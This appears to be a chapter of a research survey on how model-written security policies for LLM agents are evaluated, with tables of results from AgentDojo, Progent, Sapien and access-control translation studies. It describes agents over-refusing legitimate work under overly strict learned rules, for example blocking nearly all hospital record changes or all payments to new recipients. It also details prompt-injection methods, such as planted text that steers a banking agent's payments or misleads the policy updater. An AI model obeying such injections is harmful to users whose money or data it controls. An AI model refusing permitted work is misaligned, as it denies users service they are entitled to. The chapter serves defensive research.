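An attack test can find an over-permissive error in a policy only if one of its attacks exploits that error. An author who knows the attacks can therefore fix only the errors they exploit and leave all the others.

Suppose that every attack in a test of the bank's assistant sends money to the same account. The rule "never pay this account" would block every attack in the test, but it would not stop a real thief who uses a different account.

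AgentDojo's attacks have been public since 2024, so anyone writing a policy for it can read them. Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of AgentDojo's four settings and had a model turn the pages into rules. With these rules, the attack success rate was 0% in three settings and 0.7% in the fourth. Yu and colleagues may have written the pages without thinking about the attacks, but the scores can't show whether the attacks influenced the policies.

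Researchers also decide which attacks to count. Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo attacks that make the agent recommend a particular hotel, because Progent is not meant to stop them and an attacker who controls the hotel's information could change it directly. This is a fair reason, but the results omit attacks that some users may care about.

If no attacks succeed against rules written by a team that knew the attacks, the test still shows that the policy language can express rules that stop them and that the monitor applies those rules. If utility also stays high, the test shows that stopping the attacks did not require blocking most legitimate work. It does not show how often a bank's administrator who has never seen the attacks would write equally good rules. To measure that, one group would have to write the policy from a description of the bank, and another group would have to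 attack it afterwards.

A stronger attacker would also help, because the score would no longer depend on whether the model falls for a planted instruction. Tiffany and colleagues gave their attacker complete control of the agent when they tested Sapien. *SPIDES* (2026) does the same with browser agents, for which an operator labels the elements of each page. Any harmful click that the rules permit would count against the system, even if today's models would refuse to make it. Across five models, no attack succeeded under this worst-case assumption. But *SPIDES* uses its own benchmark, so the test can still miss attacks that its designers did not think of.

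### Asking the user instead of blocking

An agent under a strict policy can still complete its tasks if the system asks the user about a forbidden call instead of refusing it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual comparison is unfair to strict policies because researchers don't let the protected agent ask for approval, but compare it with an unprotected agent that would, in real products, ask before every risky action. They propose counting how many approvals each agent needs.

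Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, uses the labels and rules of Fides but also knows what the rules are, so it can plan around them. It avoids reading untrusted text unless it has to. When it does have to, it can ask the user to endorse the text once, instead of asking about every later action. These are the results on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approvals |
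| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label rule forbids the call | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Fides, which also hides untrusted text from the planner | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

Approval counts are totals over all the tasks each agent completed, averaged over five repetitions. With a newer model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and Fides needed 36.8, although Fides completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%).

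The last three agents follow the same policy, so much of the utility loss that a strict policy seems to cause depends on how the agent works. This may also explain the poor result for the Fides policy under FORGE. Palumbo and colleagues applied the policy to an ordinary agent that reads untrusted text directly, and their result of 33.2% is close to the 35.5% that Kolluri and colleagues found for an ordinary agent with the same rules.

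PRUDENTIA did even better on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses copies of Reddit and the programming site GitLab. It needed no approvals in 84 test cases and no attack succeeded, while between 15% and 61% of attacks hijacked the unprotected agent, depending on the model and the site. But the user asked only for a comment or an upvote, which the agent can do without reading what strangers have written, unlike paying a bill.

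No person approved anything in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues counted the forbidden calls in each successful run and assumed that a user would have approved them. They also assumed that the user would stop any action an attacker had caused, which partly explains why no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. They acknowledge that people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking. The rule writers in Yan's study approved most of the unrequested actions they were asked about, even though no attacker was trying to deceive them.

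Users may well answer more carefully when they are asked fewer questions, but each answer then matters more. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a list of ten tasks, which the user can endorse once instead of approving ten separate actions. If an attacker has added an eleventh task and the user endorses the list, the agent will do that task too, without asking.

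## Attack tests of model-generated policies

Researchers who write a policy by hand for AgentDojo can read its attacks first. A model that writes rules for a single request does not see the attacks, so a low attack success rate is better evidence of its skill at writing policies. The evidence is still imperfect, because researchers write the model's instructions and can adjust them after seeing which attacks succeed.

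### How Progent has a model write rules

A model generates Progent's task-specific rules in three steps. Shi and colleagues included the instructions for each step in the August 2025 version of their paper. Suppose a bank customer asks the assistant to "pay my landlord, like last month".

In the first step, the model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools. It removes the tools that the task does not need and restricts the arguments of the others. If the request contains a complete account number, the rule may allow only that number. If the request contains nothing explicit about an argument, the instructions tell the model to leave the argument unrestricted. This request names no account, so the first policy allows payments to anyone:

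```
allow get_transactions
allow send_money
```

This explains why Yu and colleagues found that the policy left the recipient unrestricted when they ran Progent on a similar request. The model was following its instructions, which are meant to prevent over-restrictive rules. A guessed account number would probably have blocked the real payment. Similarly, if a request mentions 12 January, the rule may fix the day and month but not the year or the time.

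In the second step, after each tool call, the model decides whether the result could help improve the rules. Its input includes the request, the tools and the call's arguments, but not the result, so text planted in the result cannot affect this decision. The answer should be yes for a lookup of past payments, and no for a call that only finishes the task, such as sending a message.

If the answer is yes, the model reads the result in the third step and writes new rules. Once it has found the landlord's account in the list of past payments, the policy might become:

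```
allow get_transactions
allow send_money  when { recipient == LANDLORD }
```

The instructions warn the model that the result may contain malicious text and tell it to use only the harmless part. The policy writer therefore has to decide which text to trust, just as the agent does.

Progent's solver catches policy updates that add permissions, but an update can be wrong without adding any. If planted text misleads the model into treating the attacker's account as the landlord's, the new rule will allow payments only to the attacker. The solver would accept that rule as a narrowing because the old one allowed payments to anyone. In a later version of the paper, Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of updates added permissions. A person who reviewed only those updates would have little work but would miss this mistake.

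### Results with GPT-4o

In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o ran the agent and also wrote the rules. These are the results on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | First policy only | With updates | Tasks completed without attacks: no defence | First policy only | With updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 45.8% | 9.7% | 2.8% | 14 of 16 | 12 | 14 |
| Slack | 80.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 20 of 21 | 13 | 19 |
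| Travel | 28.6% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 15 of 20 | 15 | 14 |
| Office | 28.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 28 of 40 | 28 | 27 |
| All | 41.2% | 3.8% | 2.2% | 77 of 97 | 68 | 74 |

The first policy alone stopped most attacks. Updates helped most on the Slack tasks, where they raised utility from 61.9% to 90.5%. This is probably because the agent often learns whom to message or which page to open only while doing those tasks. In banking, updates reduced successful attacks from 14 to 4 out of 144, which fits the landlord example.

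Rules about tool arguments also helped stop attacks. When a model could only remove whole tools before the task, 8.4% of attacks succeeded overall and 15.3% in banking.

On ASB, the benchmark with harmful tools, the attack success rate fell from 70.35% to 7.35% in the 2025 version, and the rate in the later version was 3.9%. The model that writes the policy read about the harmful tools in the same list as the legitimate tools they resembled. Whoever controls the tool descriptions therefore has some influence over the policy and can mislead the model before the agent opens any email or file.

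The later version also does better on AgentDojo, where attack success fell from 39.9% to 2.5% with the first policy alone and to 1.0% with updates. The 1.0% comes from the setting that accepts every policy expansion without asking. Refusing every expansion stopped slightly more attacks, because some expansions had allowed harmful calls.

All of these figures are dated, because GPT-4o followed planted instructions much more often than newer models do. Even in the 2025 tests, only 7.2% of attacks succeeded against an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with no defence, and Progent reduced this to 1.0%.

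### Updates written by weaker models

Shi and colleagues also had other models write the rules in 2025, while GPT-4o still ran the agent. The table gives attack success rates on all of AgentDojo:

| Model that wrote the rules | First policy only | With updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| o3-mini | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.2% | 8.1% |
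| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.1% | 19.4% |

The models' first policies were about equally good at stopping attacks, and Llama's were the best. But with updates, the policies of four of the six models let more attacks through, and Llama's let through about nine times as many. In banking, the attack success rate against Llama's policies rose from 2.1% to 31.9%. Unlike the first policies, each model wrote its updates after reading text an attacker could control.

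The attacks in these tests targeted the agent, and merely careless updates would probably have done less damage, although the weaker models may also have written worse rules for reasons unrelated to the planted text.

The later version reports attack success rates below 5% for every policy-writing model tested. Better models, changes to Progent, or both could explain the improvement.

The researchers also planted text aimed at the updater, with GPT-4o writing the rules. One kind of text was meant to prevent an update, and two others were meant to make the updater allow the attacker's tool call. The more generic of those two raised attack success from 2.8% to 12.5% in banking but only from 2.2% to 4.0% overall, and no attack with this text succeeded in the travel setting. The text meant to prevent updates lowered the overall attack success rate.

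Shi and colleagues describe the updater as robust against these attacks. That is fair for the benchmark as a whole but less reassuring for a bank, where 18 of 144 attacks succeeded. The wordings were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep revising the text until an attack succeeded.

### Policy writers that read only trusted text

One solution is to keep the policy writer from seeing anything the agent finds. Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian proposed an early design of this kind, Conseca, in 2025. Tiffany and colleagues, including Tsai and Bagdasarian, use Conseca's framework in Sapien. A model writes a policy for each request before the agent starts, and a monitor then enforces it, so an attacker who controls a bill or an email cannot change the rules.

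Shi and colleagues object that Conseca relies on a model to write the policy and doesn't check the result deterministically. They are right, but Progent's first policy has the same weakness, because its solver only compares later policies with earlier ones.

In Sapien, the policy writer receives the user's request and the tools' documentation, including the format of the data each tool returns. It writes a draft, then reviews it against a checklist that includes whether the syntax is valid and whether the policy lets the agent use the read-only tools it needs. Generating the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model, and accounted for about two thirds of the total running time.

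This isolation stops attackers from changing the rules, but the model can still misunderstand the request. A vague request such as "handle my inbox" also produces a broad policy. If the user asks the agent to reply to Bob and the inbox contains emails from two Bobs, the policy allows a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker.

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, so they planted no injections and only checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would reach the attacker's goal. An attack failed if the policy blocked a tool it needed, and succeeded if the policy allowed the attack sequence that comes with AgentDojo. In other cases, a model searched for an allowed sequence that would reach the goal, and the researchers decided any unresolved cases by hand.

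They compared Sapien with a simpler defence, in which a model reads the request and lists the tools the agent may use, with no limits on their arguments. It stands in for earlier designs like Conseca but is not a test of Conseca itself. The table gives the share of attacks that each kind of policy ruled out:

| Benchmark | List of tools | Sapien |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo (949 cases, four models) | 83–87% | 93–95% |
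| Toolathlon (212 cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 32% | 65% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks and more than 600 tools. Tiffany and colleagues wrote attacker goals for it that misuse the task's own tools and data. One attack, for example, changes a job candidate's rejection to a strong recommendation in a file that the agent has to write anyway. In 16% of the attacks that Sapien allowed on Toolathlon, the policy language could have expressed a tighter rule than the one the model wrote. The model often limited the agent to writing in a specific folder but not to a specific file.

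The agent completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks under Sapien than with no policy. The monitor rarely blocked a call on these short tasks, but when it did, the agent often could not recover. In 388 runs across four models, the monitor blocked 54 calls in 20 runs, and 11 of those 20 runs failed. In one banking task, the user asked to change a "standing order" for rent, and Sapien rejected the change because the bank's data listed the rent as a one-time payment. A policy writer with access to the data could have accounted for the mismatch, but it would also have been exposed to any text an attacker had planted in the data.

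### Rules learned from ordinary use

A model can also infer rules from what an agent normally does. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records legitimate runs during a trial period and then blocks anything that looks too different. The system tracks which tools follow one another and groups similar inputs to each tool. It turns each group into a text pattern, and a model merges the patterns into a short list that still covers all the recorded inputs. The policy also limits things like input length, processing time and time of day.

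They tested AgentGuardian on two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent, with 60 recorded runs for each. Afterwards, they tried 40 new legitimate inputs and 10 misleading ones per application:

| Application | Misleading inputs accepted | Legitimate inputs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research assistant | 0 of 10 | 5 of 40 |
| IT support | 2 of 10 | 3 of 40 |
| Both | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

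These two rates correspond more closely to over-permissive and over-restrictive errors than attack success and utility do, because the researchers decided beforehand which inputs the system should accept. But there were only 20 misleading inputs, so the true false-acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

Half of the false rejections involved unusually long inputs or processing times, and the others involved an unfamiliar order of steps. Another six legitimate runs failed because the agent's model invented a file name or proposed an irrelevant tool, and AgentGuardian blocked the call. Abaev and colleagues count these failures separately because blocking the calls was correct. Such failures rose from 6 to 37 when a smaller model ran the agent.

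One of the learned rules shows how easily a pattern can become too broad. It controls which files the research assistant may read:

```
\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt
```

The vertical bars mean "or", and `[^\s]*` matches any text without spaces. The third alternative matches any path without spaces, so the rule as printed allows the agent to read `./HR/salaries.txt`, although Abaev and colleagues say it limits the agent to text files in two folders, Cars and AI.

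Legitimate examples cannot reveal that a pattern is too permissive, because they don't include inputs the pattern should reject. Even a pattern that accepts everything fits them. Some of the patterns AgentGuardian learned from ten runs accepted any text. With 60 runs, its patterns were narrower.

The same method can also produce rules that are too strict, because it treats anything unusual as suspicious. The rule for reading files allows it only between 07:33 and 20:25, apparently because nobody used the assistant outside those hours during the trial. In the bank example, the agent might refuse to pay a customer's yearly tax bill because no such payment took place while the system was learning.

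Abaev and colleagues also assume that no attack happens during the trial period. Otherwise the system might learn to permit the attack. They suggest discarding rare inputs or having IT staff review them, but discarding rare inputs would also remove legitimate ones, such as the annual tax bill.

### Rules learned from attacks

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from the opposite kind of example, harmful runs. A model reviews each run after it ends. If it judges that the agent did something harmful, a model writes a rule describing when the danger arises, how to recognise it and how to respond. For each new request, the system adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions.

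The agent's model is asked to follow these rules, but no reference monitor enforces them, unlike the policies discussed so far. None of the guarantees about enforcement therefore apply, even if the rules are perfect. On one benchmark, the researchers added a separate guard that could block tool calls, for this and every other defence.

With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 49.0% to 0.42%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack stayed at 89.7%. AgentDojo suits a system that learns rules from successful attacks because it combines the same attacker goals with many different tasks, so a rule learned from one attack can help against later cases that are nearly the same. The system also starts with no rules, so an attack normally has to succeed before the system can learn anything. In a real bank, a customer would lose money first,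 unless the developers supplied rules from earlier attacks.

The AgentDojo figure may be optimistic for another reason. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) reports that the published evaluation code uses the benchmark's own success check to decide which runs to learn from. A deployed agent has no such check and must rely on a model's judgement.

Learning rules from harmful runs can make an agent somewhat less useful for legitimate tasks. Le and colleagues took 14 rules learned from harmful requests and applied them to the legitimate half of AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and legitimate requests for agents. Refusals rose from 0% to 5.1%, and the score for completed work fell from 66.9% to 64.7%. The score fell further, to 63.1%, when the system kept learning during the legitimate tasks. Some of those tasks involved steps that look bad on their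 own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge labelled such runs harmful, and the resulting rules then blocked similar legitimate work.

Noor and Jiang studied this weakness in November 2026. In their tests, all attempts to tamper directly with the system's judge, its stored rules or the way it organises those rules failed. The harm came from rules that the system had learned from real incidents but generalised too far. Suppose an injection makes the bank's agent pay a stranger. The system should learn to refuse payments requested only in an untrusted document, but it might instead learn to refuse all payments to new recipients, including the customer's rent to a new landlord.

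The same can happen without any attacker if the judge mistakes a legitimate but sensitive action for a harmful one. Checking each new rule against similar legitimate requests, and narrowing it if it would block them, reduced but did not eliminate the problem. In some cases the agent still refused even though the rule contained the right exception, which can happen when a model has to interpret the rule.

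The defence kept blocking the original attack throughout these tests, so the attack success rate alone would have looked perfect even though the agent was refusing legitimate requests.

### Why low attack rates can hide wrong rules

The attack success rate depends on both the agent and the policy. As a rough approximation:

```
attack success rate = a × e

a = share of test attacks that the agent tries to carry out
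e = share of those attempts that the policy allows
```

A test of the rules should measure *e*, but the published figure is the product. The success rate with no defence gives an estimate of *a*, so one can work out *e* for the 2025 banking tests of Progent:

| Agent's model | Model that wrote the rules | a | Attack success rate | e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 45.8% | 2.8% | about 6% |
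| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2.8% | 1.4% | about 50% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% | 31.9% | about 70% |

The agent with Claude has the lowest attack success rate (1.4%), but its policies seem to have stopped only half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This estimate is based on very few cases (two successful attacks instead of four), and an agent may behave differently once the monitor starts blocking its calls. Still, if the rate would have been 2.8% without the policies, a rate of 1.4% is almost no evidence of how good they are. This problem gets worse as models improve. Le and colleagues left two of their three models out of one comparison because hardly any attacks succeeded against them even without a defence.

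Tiffany and colleagues assume that the agent is hijacked, which sets *a* to 100%, so the result depends only on the policy. Even so, a policy with plainly wrong rules can score well. The lists of tools in their comparison don't restrict arguments, so a list for paying the rent would let the agent send any amount to anyone. Such lists still ruled out 83–87% of the attacks in AgentDojo, because most of those attacks needed a tool that the task did not. In Toolathlon, where the attacks used the same tools as the task, the lists ruled out 32%.

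A policy can also stop attacks by blocking too much. In the 2025 tests of Progent on Slack tasks, the first policies written by each of the six models stopped every attack. But with these policies the agent completed only 11 to 15 of the 21 tasks, compared with 20 with no policy.

How much a defence reduces task completion can also vary between benchmarks. Le and colleagues tested DRIFT, another system in which a model writes rules for the agent. Attack success was low on both AgentDojo (3.7%) and a second benchmark, AgentDyn (2.1%). DRIFT reduced the share of tasks completed from 90% to 87% on AgentDojo, but from 73% to 28% on AgentDyn. Some of the loss on AgentDyn may come from parts of DRIFT other than the model-written rules, but testing on AgentDojo alone would not have revealed it.

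## Generated rules compared with the intended rules

Researchers can also judge a policy without running attacks, by comparing the rules a model wrote with the rules people wanted. Few studies of agents do this, so some of the evidence comes from ordinary access control, where a policy sets which employees or customers may open which records. A model that turns English into rules can make the same mistakes in both settings. Rules for ordinary access control are probably easier to write, because they seldom depend on where a value such as an account number came from.

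### Four ways to mistranslate a rule

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, gave a model 372 English sentences about who may do what and asked it to turn them into rules in Rego, a widely used language for ordinary access control. In one version of the experiment, the model wrote each rule from a single prompt. In the other, software guided the same model through several stages. The model first picked out the person, action, resource and any conditions. The software compared these with a list of names the organisation uses, and the model then wrote the rule. If the compiler or a style checker found a fault, the model could correct the rule up to three times.

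The single prompt gave a correct rule for 15.3% of the sentences, and the staged version for 50.3%. Most of the difference comes from sentences for which the single prompt produced no code at all:

| | Single prompt | Staged version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences that led to code | 77 of 372 | 206 of 372 |
| Correct rules | 57 | 187 |
| Correct rules for the 77 sentences that both versions translated | 57 (74%) | 70 (91%) |

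If the single prompt had produced code for 206 sentences and kept its 74% accuracy, it would have given about 152 correct rules, or 41% of the total.

Failing to produce a rule is also less dangerous than producing a wrong one, because somebody is likely to notice the failure. When the staged version cannot find the person, action or resource in a sentence, it stops and tells the administrator what is missing. It rejected 166 sentences this way, although the dataset's annotations list all three elements for each.

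Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe four errors that neither a compiler nor a style checker can detect:

| Error | Intended rule | Generated rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing deny rule | Never pay an account on the fraud list | Forbid everything by default, with no mention of the list |
| Dropped condition | Managers may read reports about their own team | Managers may read reports |
| Role in place of a person | The assigned nurse may read the patient's record | Any nurse may read the patient's record |
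| Undefined result treated as "allow" | Allow payments of up to 500 and no others | Allow payments of up to 500, with no answer for others |

The first error does no harm while the policy contains only the default, which blocks all payments. But once the bank adds a rule that allows payments, nothing stops a payment to an account on the fraud list. The effect of the last error depends on the program that requests the decision. Unless a Rego policy sets a default, a request that matches no rule gets the result "undefined" instead of "no". A program that blocks payments only when the result is "no" will let a payment of 900 through.

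The researchers counted such errors in the 77 sentences that both versions had translated. Eight sentences needed a deny rule, and the single prompt produced three of these rules while the staged version produced seven. Five sentences had an ownership condition, such as "their own records". The single prompt kept two of these conditions and the staged version kept all five. Nine sentences had a status condition, such as "pending", of which the single prompt kept five and the staged version kept all nine. The differences in the published percentages, such as 40% against 100% for ownership, therefore come from three or four rules in each category.

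The staged version's perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because it has a built-in check that looks for words signaling ownership or status and sends a rule back if the matching condition is missing. It has no such check for a condition like "during business hours". All 77 rules from the single prompt had a correct default, but the prompt included an instruction to set one.

### Valid rules with the wrong meaning

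Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy call a rule correct if it compiles, satisfies the style checker and passes tests that their software generates. The tests contain requests that the rule should allow and requests that it should refuse, but the software adjusts these requests to fit the rule. If a request that should succeed lacks a value that the rule requires, the software adds the value. If a request that should fail satisfies the rule, the software changes the request until it fails.

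A rule with a dropped condition can pass such tests. If the bank's rule caps payments at 500 but does not limit recipients, a payment of 100 succeeds and a payment of 900 fails. The software then counts the rule as correct, because no test includes a payment of 100 to a stranger. The researchers acknowledge that their measure does not establish that a rule has the intended meaning, and they plan to have separate models or people write the tests.

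In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used different models to write the policies and the tests. They collected 228 public software repositories that use Cedar, Rego or OpenFGA, which derives access from relationships such as team membership. The policies in these repositories all concern ordinary access control. For each repository, one model wrote a policy from the code, comments and documentation, without seeing the developers' own policy, and corrected it when the language's validator reported errors. A model from another company then read the same material and wrote test requests, each with an expected answer of "allow" or "deny".

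An application's intended policy is often spread across its documentation, code and comments. In an online bookshop's repository, the documentation states that publishers can view their own books, but only the code defines who owns a book. A comment in the code adds an exception that lets a publisher called Dante view a specific book owned by William. In a trial with 12 Cedar repositories, the generated policies gave the expected answer in 91.9% of tests when the model had all the material, 63.8% when it had only the code, and 57.9% when it had only the documentation. A service that translates an administrator's English sentence into a rule may likewise miss parts of the intended policy that appear elsewhere.

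These are the results for all 228 repositories:

| Language | Valid after correction | Decisions that matched the tests | Sampled tests that people judged correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenFGA | 100% | 98.2–99.6% | 96.9% |
| Cedar | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% | 93.1% |
| Rego | 99–100% | 76.3–80.2% | 91.5% |

Almost every Rego policy was valid, but the Rego policies gave an unexpected answer in a fifth to a quarter of the tests. OpenFGA did better mainly because its tests were simpler. About 82% of them depended on at most one condition, whereas even the bank's one-sentence policy has three. More than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more.

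Faulty tests explain some of the disagreement. Two reviewers checked 130 tests for each language and rejected 8.5% of the Rego tests. Even if every faulty test had caused a disagreement, more than a tenth of the Rego decisions would still have been wrong.

The true agreement may also be lower than the table suggests. Mostofa and colleagues have the test-writing model recheck any test that disagrees with the policy. In the bookshop, for example, one test expected a refusal, but the policy allowed the request. When the model rechecked the test, it found a comment that gives the user access to that book and corrected the test. That was reasonable, but the model doesn't recheck a faulty test that happens to agree with a faulty policy. For OpenFGA and Rego, the test-writing model also has to use the names that appear in the generated policy, so it cannot test anything that the policy leaves out.

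Both models can also misread the same material in the same way. The developers of a photo-sharing application wrote a policy that lets one user, JoePublic, open a particular album. The generated policy lets any logged-in user open it, and it passed all 16 tests. Mostofa and colleagues consider this an improvement, and the user's name suggests they may be right. But if the developers meant only one person, the generated policy is too permissive. The tests could not have revealed this error because the material both models read did not contain the name.

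Between 41% and 56% of the developers' policies fail their own language's validator, so they are an imperfect standard for judging the generated ones. An invalid policy can still have the right meaning, however. A monitoring platform had four OpenFGA files that failed, and all four became valid when the researchers added a small configuration file. In 20 Cedar repositories where all the developers' policies were valid, the generated policies made the same decision as the developers' in 84% to 87% of 1,450 requests.

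### A policy that blocks nearly every change

Hong and colleagues had models write 88 rules for an agent that works with hospital records, and coded 23 of them by hand. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* presents a system in which a model translates the whole list into Cedar. The researchers added some further rules taken from Hong and colleagues' code, then replayed recorded runs of the agent to see which ones the Cedar rules would have blocked. Many runs only look things up, so the informative ones are those in which the agent tried to change a record, for example by ordering a drug:

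| Recorded tasks | Runs with an attempted change | Blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary tasks | 259 | 253 (98%) |
| Tasks designed to provoke violations | 99 | 99 (100%) |

The runs came from three versions of the agent, and the rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in each group.

The researchers present this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones. They say they measured coverage, not whether the agent could still do its job. But a single rule that forbids all changes would have scored 100% in every group. The ordinary tasks are the sort of work a hospital would buy such an agent to do, so a 98% block rate on them is more worrying than reassuring.

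The number of times each rule fired supports the same conclusion. One rule requires the agent to restate which patient a record belongs to before changing it, and another requires confirmation of every change. Each fired 416 times, which suggests that together they blocked almost every change. The rule that requires an allergy check before a prescription fired three times.

The translation may still be faithful. If the English policy requires confirmation and nobody in the recorded runs gave it, the policy does forbid those changes. The fault would then be in the policy, which models wrote for a benchmark whose tasks already existed. To find out whether the policy is too strict, somebody would have to mark which of the blocked changes a hospital would have wanted. The researchers found in their own field tests that developers tend to switch off protection that is too strict.

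### What AgentSpec's precision and recall count

Two standard measures, precision and recall, would separate good blocking from bad. Precision is the share of blocked actions that were dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous actions that the rules blocked. A policy that blocks everything has perfect recall but poor precision.

In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) had OpenAI's o1, now an old model, write ten rules for an agent that controls a simulated household robot. They gave o1 ten safety guidelines and 25 examples of risky tasks. They report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%.

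These labels do not match the researchers' description of their measurements. They report that the rules stopped 95.56% of risky tasks, which is recall. They say they could calculate the other figure because the benchmark also contains a safe version of the tasks, such as pouring water onto a plant instead of a laptop. Of the two measures, only precision requires safe tasks.

The two labels may simply have been swapped. The benchmark has 250 risky tasks, and 225 remained after the researchers took out the examples. The rules stopped 95.56% of these, which is 215. If the rules had also stopped 88 safe tasks, their precision would have been:

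```
215 / (215 + 88) = 70.96%
```

The number 88 is a reconstruction, since the paper gives only the percentages. It also conflicts with the researchers' explanation that recall was 71% partly because the rules missed some unsafe tasks. Those missed tasks could not have lowered recall that far if the rules stopped 96% of the risky tasks.

The confusion has spread to a survey of agent products by a different Wang and colleagues, which cites the recall of 70.96% as evidence that the generated rules missed nearly 30% of the necessary constraints. Both figures are percentages of tasks, not constraints. The experiment also did not test whether a model can work out which constraints are necessary, because the researchers running it supplied the ten guidelines themselves. If the labels were swapped, the rules missed about 4% of the risky tasks, and nearly 30% of the tasks they blocked were harmless.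 The main problem would then be that the rules are too strict.

### Rules that are too specific or too abstract

Some of o1's rules blocked too much. One guideline prohibited the robot from pouring liquids where this would be unsafe, but o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water the plants. Another of its rules made a self-driving car stop abruptly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres, while the rule that Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote by hand adjusts the car's following and overtaking distances.

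Other rules covered too little. In tests with an agent that writes and runs code, o1's rules protected only the sensitive files it was given as examples, not similar ones. The rules stopped 87.26% of the risky code. For the car, o1's rule applied a speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane.

GPT-5 made both kinds of mistake in a later study of agents, *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), which had it write rules for recognising that an agent has just caused harm and for repairing the damage. One rule for a household robot checked for a metal fork in the microwave and would have missed other dangerous objects. Another stated that a microwave may cause a fire hazard, which is true but doesn't distinguish dangerous uses from safe ones, such as warming up a potato.

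The agent's own model interprets these plain-English rules, so a vague rule can still work if the model fills in the rest sensibly. GPT-5's rules detected 85% of 557 incidents involving code, 96% of 149 in the household and 89% of 44 in a web browser. The researchers decided by hand whether an incident had occurred. Those figures cover only runs that ended in harm, so they don't measure how often a vague rule raises a false alarm. Xiao and colleagues also tried 85 safe tasks and had no false alarms, but they used rules that people had written.

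A harmful example alone does not determine how far a model should generalise. Somebody also has to tell the model which similar actions people still want to allow.

### Rules inferred from past decisions

A model can also write rules from a record of what people have allowed and refused, instead of from a description. Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation, Not Selection*, tested this for ordinary access control. They invented two companies with nine access rules each, so they knew which rules a model should find. For each company they simulated a log of 2,000 allowed and 600 refused requests, and held back a fifth of each log for testing.

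Claude Opus 5 read a sample of the log and proposed rules. A program discarded every proposal that was too broad, meaning it would have allowed a request that was refused in the log. The program then chose a small set of the remaining rules that covered the allowed requests. At first, 53% of the proposals were too broad. The share fell to 27% after the model was given the refused requests that its proposals would have allowed.

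The best results came from combining the model's proposals with those of an older method, which looks for features that several allowed requests have in common:

| | Older method alone | With the model's proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended rules with a close match, company 1 | 80% | 96% |
| Intended rules with a close match, company 2 | 93% | 98% |
| New requests wrongly allowed, company 1 | 4.8% | 1.3% |
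| New requests wrongly allowed, company 2 | 1.3% | 0.2% |

The model helped most with rules that had left few traces in the log, because it could guess from the names what a sensible rule would be. In one run for the first company, it found close matches for all nine rules. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names with meaningless codes, it found close matches for three. Guessing from names is useful when a company's rules are conventional, but it may go wrong when they are unusual.

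More than one rule can also fit the same log. In the same run, the model recovered eight rules exactly but replaced the ninth with a broader rule that covered the same 54 allowed requests. Nothing in the log could distinguish the two, and the broader rule later allowed a request that the intended policy refuses. A real log also records the old system's decisions, including its mistakes.

An agent can predict a user's decisions from earlier ones without writing rules. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, about 200 people imagined training a personal assistant and decided whether it could share particular data with particular tools. A model then predicted each person's decisions with 85.1% accuracy, using that person's other answers and those of similar people.

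The 85.1% accuracy is only about 16 percentage points higher than a program would have achieved by approving everything, because 69% of the decisions were approvals. Without any of the person's earlier answers, the system was right 66.9% of the time. It also predicted approval for 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, which would be over-permissive errors. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it decided only the requests it was confident about, but it then left about three quarters of requests to the user. The test included only answers of "always" and "never", and left out cases in which people had wanted to decide each time.

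Even a perfect prediction of users' permissions would repeat their mistakes. No participant's permissions completely matched the researchers' list of the data that each task needed. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. But the list is not the intended policy either, because participants withheld a child's name in 65% of the cases where a task called for it, and many may have done so deliberately.

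### When the text has two readings

All of these studies need a right answer to compare with, and they get it in different ways:

| Study | Setting | What counts as the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy | Ordinary access control | Tests that software adjusts to fit the rule |
| Mostofa and colleagues | Ordinary access control | Tests that another model writes from the same material |
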